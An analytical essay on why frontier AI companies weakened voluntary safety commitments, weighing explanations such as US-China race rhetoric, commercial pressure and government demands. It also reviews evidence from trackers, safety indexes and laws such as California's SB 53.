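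With only two countries at the frontier, an agreement would have few parties. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects could not afford to train a frontier model today, but they would matter more if training became much cheaper during a long pause.

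How good the checks must be depends on how close the race is. If America is three months ahead, a violation that goes unnoticed for three months could erase its lead. With a two-year lead, the same violation would do far less damage. This is a reason to want both a lead and an agreement, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement before either country has decided to sign one.

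Verification matters most for long pauses. A company with a three-month lead can spend two weeks on extra tests for biological weapons without losing its lead, and can tighten the security of its weights without slowing down much. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about regulation. They accept that an American lead has some value, but think governments should weigh that value against the cost of a safety rule, as they do for medicines and cars.

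## Did the rhetoric cause the changes or only justify them?

A company that justifies a policy by citing a race between nations may have adopted it for other reasons, even if the argument is sound. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. A month later, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework and gave reasons unrelated to China. OpenAI is unlikely to have changed its mind about China in those few weeks, but it was writing for a different audience.

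### Reasons that suit the audience

In 1940, the sociologist C. Wright Mills described how people learn which reasons for their conduct are acceptable in each setting. He studied the language people use to give these reasons, which he called vocabularies of motive, rather than their inner drives, according to the encyclopedia entry *vocabularies of motive*. A manager who closes a factory may talk to shareholders about profit and to the town about saving the company's other jobs, and both reasons may be true.

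According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the sociologists who followed Mills sorted people's explanations into justifications, excuses, apologies and disclaimers, and largely stopped asking what had actually motivated people. On its own, Mills's approach can suggest why Google talked about democracies when it deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance, but not why Google deleted them.

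But a justification can also be part of a cause, because people may decide against doing something if they can't think of an acceptable explanation for it. After its employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google would have struggled to defend work on weapons. By 2025, it could cite competition between nations, an explanation that many people in Washington accepted. Even if this argument didn't create the wish to do military work, it could have made that wish easier to act on. So the useful question about each change is whether the company would have made it at that time without the argument.

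### Calling something a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the second idea, securitization theory, in 1998. In this theory, someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation, and asks for urgent measures that normal rules would not allow. If the audience agrees, the issue becomes a security matter. The theory is about how people come to treat an issue as a threat, whether or not it is one.

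The rhetoric can also fail to persuade, as it did when the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws despite warnings about losing to China. By calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could impose penalties unavailable in an ordinary contract dispute. One court rejected the label and another accepted it.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied the theory to 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the media. It separated the language of threats, which names an adversary and supports exceptional measures, from the language of risks, which describes how harm could arise and supports precautions. It counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The table shows how often two of the paper's codes appeared in that report and in President Biden's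 2023 executive order on AI.

| Share of all codes in the text | Security commission's report | Biden's executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The labs' first safety frameworks read much more like Biden's order. But this study was small, and the researchers chose the texts themselves.

They also point out that a security argument can make rules stricter. If Washington made labs guard their model weights against China, terrorists would find it harder to get the weights too. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) similarly finds that America, the EU and China all describe AI as a security problem but respond through their existing institutions, which in China means comprehensive regulation by the state. Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that Beijing has used security language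 to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

The audience also matters. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that Americans are readier than Europeans to treat commercial AI as a security issue, partly because European firms have had good experiences in Chinese markets. A literature review by He and Heeks, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (2025), concludes that officials and commentators drive talk of a cold war largely because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security.

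Securitization theory fits governments better than it fits the labs, because a government needs people to accept an exception to the normal rules, while a company can rewrite a voluntary promise without asking anyone. The company's audience is the staff, customers and critics who might object afterwards.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | What changes |
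|---|---|---|---|
| National-competition rhetoric made the change possible | After the rhetoric spread in 2024 | China, democracies or American leadership | Limits that slow the country loosen, and security against foreign states tightens |
| The company sincerely changed its view of China | After new evidence, such as DeepSeek's R1 | The same reason for every audience | Some changes cost the company money |
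| Commercial competition | Around rivals' releases and fundraising | "Competitors" or "other developers" | Rules that delay products or annoy customers |
| Dangerous capabilities were hard to measure | When test results become ambiguous | Technical problems with tests | Thresholds and tests, but not limits on military use |
| Government pressure | After a demand, a contract or a new law | Official language | Whatever the customer or regulator cares about |
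| The promises were unrealistic | As an expensive safeguard falls due | What one company can achieve | The most demanding promises |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to separate. Holden Karnofsky believed Anthropic could secure its weights against states only by slowing down drastically. If he was right, its promise was unrealistic mainly for a company unwilling to fall behind.

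### Some changes came too early

OpenAI loosened its limits on military use in January 2024, and Anthropic did the same that June. Both acted before their chief executives published essays about the rivalry, and neither cited a race between nations. Meta and Google cited such a race when they loosened their own limits over the next eight months. The companies were already moving towards military work when the explanation changed, which suggests that the rhetoric was not necessary for the policy changes.

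OpenAI could have used the argument about Chinese competition in January 2024, because Mark Zuckerberg had been making it since 2018. That year, he told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Transformer contrasts this with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China, but he was also testifying after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, when Facebook had a new reason to fear regulation.

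A change of view about China explains little about why Anthropic changed its promise to pause. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic made the promise, Amodei asked the Senate to protect America's lead, so he evidently thought the lead and the promise were compatible. Staff were discussing something like version 3.0 of the RSP by January 2025, before Vice President Vance's speech in Paris and the White House's plan for winning the race. The political climate of 2025 did not start that discussion, though it may have influenced the outcome.

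The commercial explanation also has a timing problem, because a company whose value keeps rising will make each policy change at a higher valuation than the last, even if the change has nothing to do with money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when it made the promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that every weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation, and that Anthropic dropped the promise the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation.

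*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also tracks Anthropic's grades from SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management. SaferAI cut the grade from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week of the October 2024 revision, because Anthropic had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation kept rising. Investors may not have wanted weaker promises, but there is no sign that they penalized Anthropic for them.

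### The wording mostly names companies

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses about rivals refer to other developers, not to countries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the heading remains in *Version 3.4* (2026). As worded, these policies present the problem as commercial competition.

Mills's idea is a reason for caution here too. If a company mentions China because it is writing to the White House, it might leave China out because it is writing for safety researchers and foreign regulators. The conditions that trigger a clause are better evidence of a company's motives than its wording. A careless developer anywhere can trigger OpenAI's clause, and a company worried only about China would have written a narrower one.

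Commercial competition doesn't explain everything either. Meta faces plenty of it, yet in April 2026 it made its safety framework much less dependent on rivals. That moved its rules in the opposite direction from its competitors' rules, but Zuckerberg was still calling for American leadership that August.

### Some clauses changed in the wrong direction

A company worried about China should want better protection against Chinese spies. Yet Anthropic twice narrowed its security standard, each time excluding some threats from foreign states. This counts heavily against the explanation that competition between nations caused the changes. The changes fit the view that the original promises were too demanding, especially since Anthropic made the second one just before it introduced the safeguards.

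Measurement problems explain some of the technical changes. OpenAI replaced its scorecard after deciding that one of the tests behind it was flawed, and Anthropic revised its thresholds after its biology results became ambiguous. But not knowing how dangerous its model is gives a company no obvious reason to make its safeguards depend on a rival's or to accept military customers.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is the best evidence for the national explanation. Anthropic named China and gave up revenue, although it also had a commercial interest in the ban. If the company had not been concerned about China, it is hard to see why it would have excluded customers based on their owners' nationality but not excluded other potential competitors.

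A company that must meet a legal minimum may feel freer to loosen its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, and calls the RSP the company's voluntary view of best practice. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause five months after California's governor signed SB 53, but it did not include the new law among the difficulties it listed.

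### What courts, investors and staff have heard

The best direct evidence is in court records, which show that the Pentagon's demands as a customer led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude. The Pentagon's argument was about who controls military operations, not about competing with China.

Amodei's leaked memo to staff is less useful, even though people may be franker in a memo they expect to stay private. It was about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, not about why Anthropic had changed its own policies.

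Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 had another audience. The website The State of AI points out that risk factors in such a filing are legal statements for which a company can be liable. This liability makes Anthropic less likely to hide a serious risk, but also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the risks took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

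Anthropic told investors that influential politicians had criticized its views on AI safety, and that it could suffer "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risks the company listed include investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic expected to keep speaking out anyway. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic felt political pressure, but it does not link that pressure to any change in the RSP.

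The filing is more informative about commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. He also concluded that the company would not slow down alone, except to let in outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Either its plans had changed or it was willing to do more than it had told investors. The delay came after the company had sold its shares, so it is weak evidence that commercial pressure didn't matter.

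Anthropic had been more accommodating to customers in September, when it was close to publishing the filing. It said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60 per cent less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which was warning customers to expect mistaken interruptions. The announcement fits the commercial explanation, but a more accurate filter would also interrupt fewer legitimate requests, without any loss of safety.

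Investors can be an audience for the national argument too. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) recounts that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". Palantir sells software to armed forces, so a war would be good for its sales. Anthropic mentioned authoritarian surveillance in its own filing and promised to work with free societies. It has given that reason to senators, the Pentagon and investors, which is some evidence that the company is sincere.

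Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later resigned, said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He also accused the company of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. A departing critic has little reason to call his former colleagues sincere, so that claim is easier to believe. But he joined too late to have seen the changes of 2024 and 2025.

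The oldest evidence is a 2017 claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". A *New Yorker* investigation, discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), reported the claim. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when US intelligence officials asked Altman for his source, he answered "I've heard things".

The investigation also reported that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once proposed raising money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* notes that OpenAI called that description "ridiculous", but former employees stood by it. Some of those who described the plan had left OpenAI, and one, Jack Clark, had helped found a competitor. If the accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders saw rivalry between countries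 as a way to raise money years before the company had a safety framework. That would make their later use of the argument look less sincere, but it wouldn't explain any particular clause.

### Could the rhetoric have worked through governments?

The rhetoric could have influenced even a company that never mentioned China, by preventing laws that would have bound its competitors. Abiri thinks treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

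In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI also cited competition with China in its letter to Newsom about SB 53, but he signed that bill. SB 53 was much less demanding than SB 1047, so the argument may have helped weaken the law even though it did not stop it.

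Congress did not create a licensing agency in the year and a half between Altman's proposal and Trump's return to office. Rhetoric about national competition was less dominant then, so it can't be the only reason there was no federal law when Anthropic dropped its promise. It may have made such a law less likely afterwards. Transformer, which presents much of the evidence for the industry's influence, discloses that its main funder also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

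### What the published texts cannot settle

A published policy shows what a company decided to tell people, but not which drafts it rejected, who wanted the change or what the company would have done if China had no AI industry. Large companies also rarely have a single motive. Karnofsky emphasised different reasons for rewriting the RSP than Anthropic's announcement did, and board members may have had other reasons for voting for the change.

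Dated internal documents would help most. If Google drafted its new AI principles before the 2024 election, it could not have originally decided to delete the pledges to please President Trump. An Anthropic board paper that compared the drawbacks of a pause with a named competitor's lead would show whether the company was worried about OpenAI or DeepSeek. So far, lawsuits have brought out such documents about the dispute with the Pentagon, but not about the changes to the safety frameworks.

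## What has kept voluntary commitments in place?

Outsiders can rarely establish why a company changed a promise, but they can check some of what it did while the promise was in effect. Several groups have scored AI companies on this since the start of 2025. They worked mostly from what the companies publish, so their scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how much restraint they show.

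### Promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic test of the eight commitments made to the Biden White House. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

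The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, Anthropic second with 80 and Apple last with 13. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. But the average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

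A company that scored zero for security may still have had good security, because the researchers counted only evidence that companies had published themselves, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each question about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and so kept the promise by default. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent. The researchers also could not tell whether a company would have done the same things without promising anything.

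Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other signatories averaged 41 per cent. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. Its six members are also among the largest developers and may simply have had more to publish.

### The Seoul deadline

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had missed at least part of the pledge. Six of the ten had fallen short altogether and four had partly complied, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project also graded the quality of the policies and gave the six fully compliant companies no higher than a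 B-, because it found their risk thresholds vague.

Four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that IBM instead summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

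The 12 published frameworks contain few firm promises for their length. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

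Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policy documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a detailed policy would score higher than a careful one with a thin policy.

No tracker has found a way to score the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. A company that never reports a crossing appears to have kept the promise, whether its models are safe or it hasn't tested them thoroughly.

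### The 2026 AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no safety framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments.

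The three leading companies got between B+ and B- for sharing information, but D+ or D for their readiness to control AI that might match or exceed human abilities. This is partly because nobody yet knows how to control such AI reliably.

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. This is plainly true of Anthropic but less clear for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind had promised from the start to pause "or implement additional protocols". Meta replaced the word "Stop" but still requires safeguards before work on its most dangerous models continues.

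The reviewers had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and the institute acknowledged that it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades leave out two of the best examples of restraint so far, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay in training its next model.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute also campaigns on the risks it grades, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights. But Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. If he is right, the index may help keep some promises in place as well as measure them, though xAI declined to answer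 the survey this year after taking part in every earlier edition.

### How often do revisions weaken a promise?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks 710 individual commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions. In 75 per cent of the changes Zhu traced, the company had weakened or removed a commitment.

That figure describes the direction of the changes better than their importance. Deleting a promise to pause and narrowing a promise to consult experts each count as one change. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a promise in one way and weakened it in another. A system built on Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the results individually, but no second person coded them.

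Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64 per cent of significant changes, the reader would not learn this. The share was 70 per cent for weakenings and 52 per cent for strengthenings. For 30 per cent of significant changes, the account did not mention the type of commitment involved.

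Companies vary widely in how they explain changes to their safety policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for each revision of its RSP from version 2.2 onward. xAI published no account of its four revisions. The Seoul commitments asked companies to explain changes to their approach, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

### Which promises lasted?

| Kind of promise | How far companies kept it | What happened in revisions | Main cost to the company | Can outsiders check it? |
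|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing reports | All 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do, and 12 of 20 Seoul signatories published a framework | Mostly survived, and Anthropic added Risk Reports | Staff time | Easily |
| Testing | The leading companies publish results, but few outsiders review them independently | Survived, though OpenAI relaxed its rules for fine-tuned models | Delay before a release | Partly |
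| Security | The average score for protecting weights was 17 per cent | Anthropic kept its existing level but narrowed it, and stopped promising a higher one | Slower research, and very expensive at the highest levels | Hardly at all |
| Limits on use | No study has measured it | OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened military bans, while Anthropic kept two limits | Lost contracts | The wording easily, the actual use rarely |
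| Stopping | Few companies have faced the test | Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made room for rivals' weak safeguards | Lost sales and a lost lead | Only when a company reports that it has reached a threshold |

The burden of keeping each commitment explains most of this pattern. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, it dropped promises that would have become burdensome later and kept less demanding ones about procedure. According to Williams and Freund, it still has an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. It also kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already built.

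Anthropic credits its policy with making it build safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It says some other companies then built similar classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it suggests one reason a safeguard might stay in place after the wording of the promise behind it changes, which is that keeping a working safeguard takes much less effort than building it.

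Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude are an exception to the pattern, because the company kept them even though doing so hurt it badly. The limits were narrow, the company could explain them in a sentence, and its chief executive had defended them in public, so abandoning them would have been embarrassing. OpenAI also accepted a setback when it briefly paused some of its work on Astra.

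Vague promises last partly because almost nothing can break them. One White House commitment was to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitment is vague enough to allow both, so it does not need rewriting.

When a promise is easy to check, a company has a harder time breaking it quietly, and so has more reason to rewrite it before it falls due. Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons, which was about as clear as such a pledge can be. The promises that are easiest to check also tend to be the easiest to keep, and with so few companies to compare, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these two traits on whether a promise lasts.

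### What the new laws enforce

Laws now require some of what companies once committed to voluntarily. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy, which was partly meant to encourage such rules. The laws mostly require companies to have a safety framework and disclose it, and do much less to specify how strict it must be.

| Law | What a large developer must do | Maximum fine | May it weaken its framework? |
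|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | Probably on similar terms, since New York largely followed California's model |
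| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and each update to it | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, as long as it still meets the criteria |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Signing the European Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The Code comes closest to setting a minimum standard, because the AI Office can compare a company's framework with the Code's criteria. California instead holds each company to a standard that the company largely writes itself.

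Suppose a developer in California has promised to pause training if a model reaches a certain level before the safeguards are ready, and this happens. If the developer keeps training without changing the promise, the state could fine it for breaking its own framework. But if it deletes the promise first and publishes its reasons within 30 days, it has apparently obeyed the law. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

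SB 53 therefore makes it riskier for a company to break a promise but hardly any riskier to remove one, and it gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The fine is trivial for a company like Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It announced the change, explained it at length and published the marked-up text. The law requires less than that, so it did not prevent the change.

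Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change to a commitment as well as justify the revision. A sincere justification can still leave out much of what changed. The list wouldn't stop a company from weakening its policy, but critics could see that it had without comparing two long documents line by line. The state laws may not last if President Trump's task force succeeds in challenging them.

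### One document for the law, another for everything else

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two sets of rules. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in addition to its voluntary RSP. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The company described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. It said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific regulations.

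There is a sensible reason to keep a company's voluntary safety policy separate from its SB 53 compliance document. If every ambitious goal could lead to a fine, companies would stop publishing them. But the separation may leave the most demanding promises unenforceable under the law. If regulators treat the compliance document as the official framework, a company could break or delete a promise in its voluntary policy without violating SB 53 or having to justify the change. No court appears to have settled this.

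A document written to meet legal requirements can also cover more risks than a voluntary one. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons. Its later Frontier Governance Framework, written to match the laws of California and the EU, covers harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legal requirements therefore seem to have brought back subjects that the company had dropped voluntarily. But a document can cover a risk without setting a threshold at which the company must act.

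Zhu found that Anthropic's voluntary policy, the RSP, is easier to check than its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Readers can compare every version of the RSP. The framework lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so readers can't verify the list.

### The chemical industry's experience

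American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the industry's main trade association had to sign up to codes on safety and pollution, but companies that fell short faced no explicit sanctions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

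Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much higher on the White House commitments than other signatories did. That makes AI look more encouraging, but the scores measure what companies publish. King and Lenox could measure pollution itself, because a federal law required American factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. No comparable public register exists for stolen model weights, failed safeguards or models that crossed a threshold.

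*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes companies "grading their own homework" as a practice with a chequered record in many industries. It proposes independent auditors with secure access to information that companies don't publish. How useful the White House Accord's promised auditors are to the public will depend on whether they may publish their findings.
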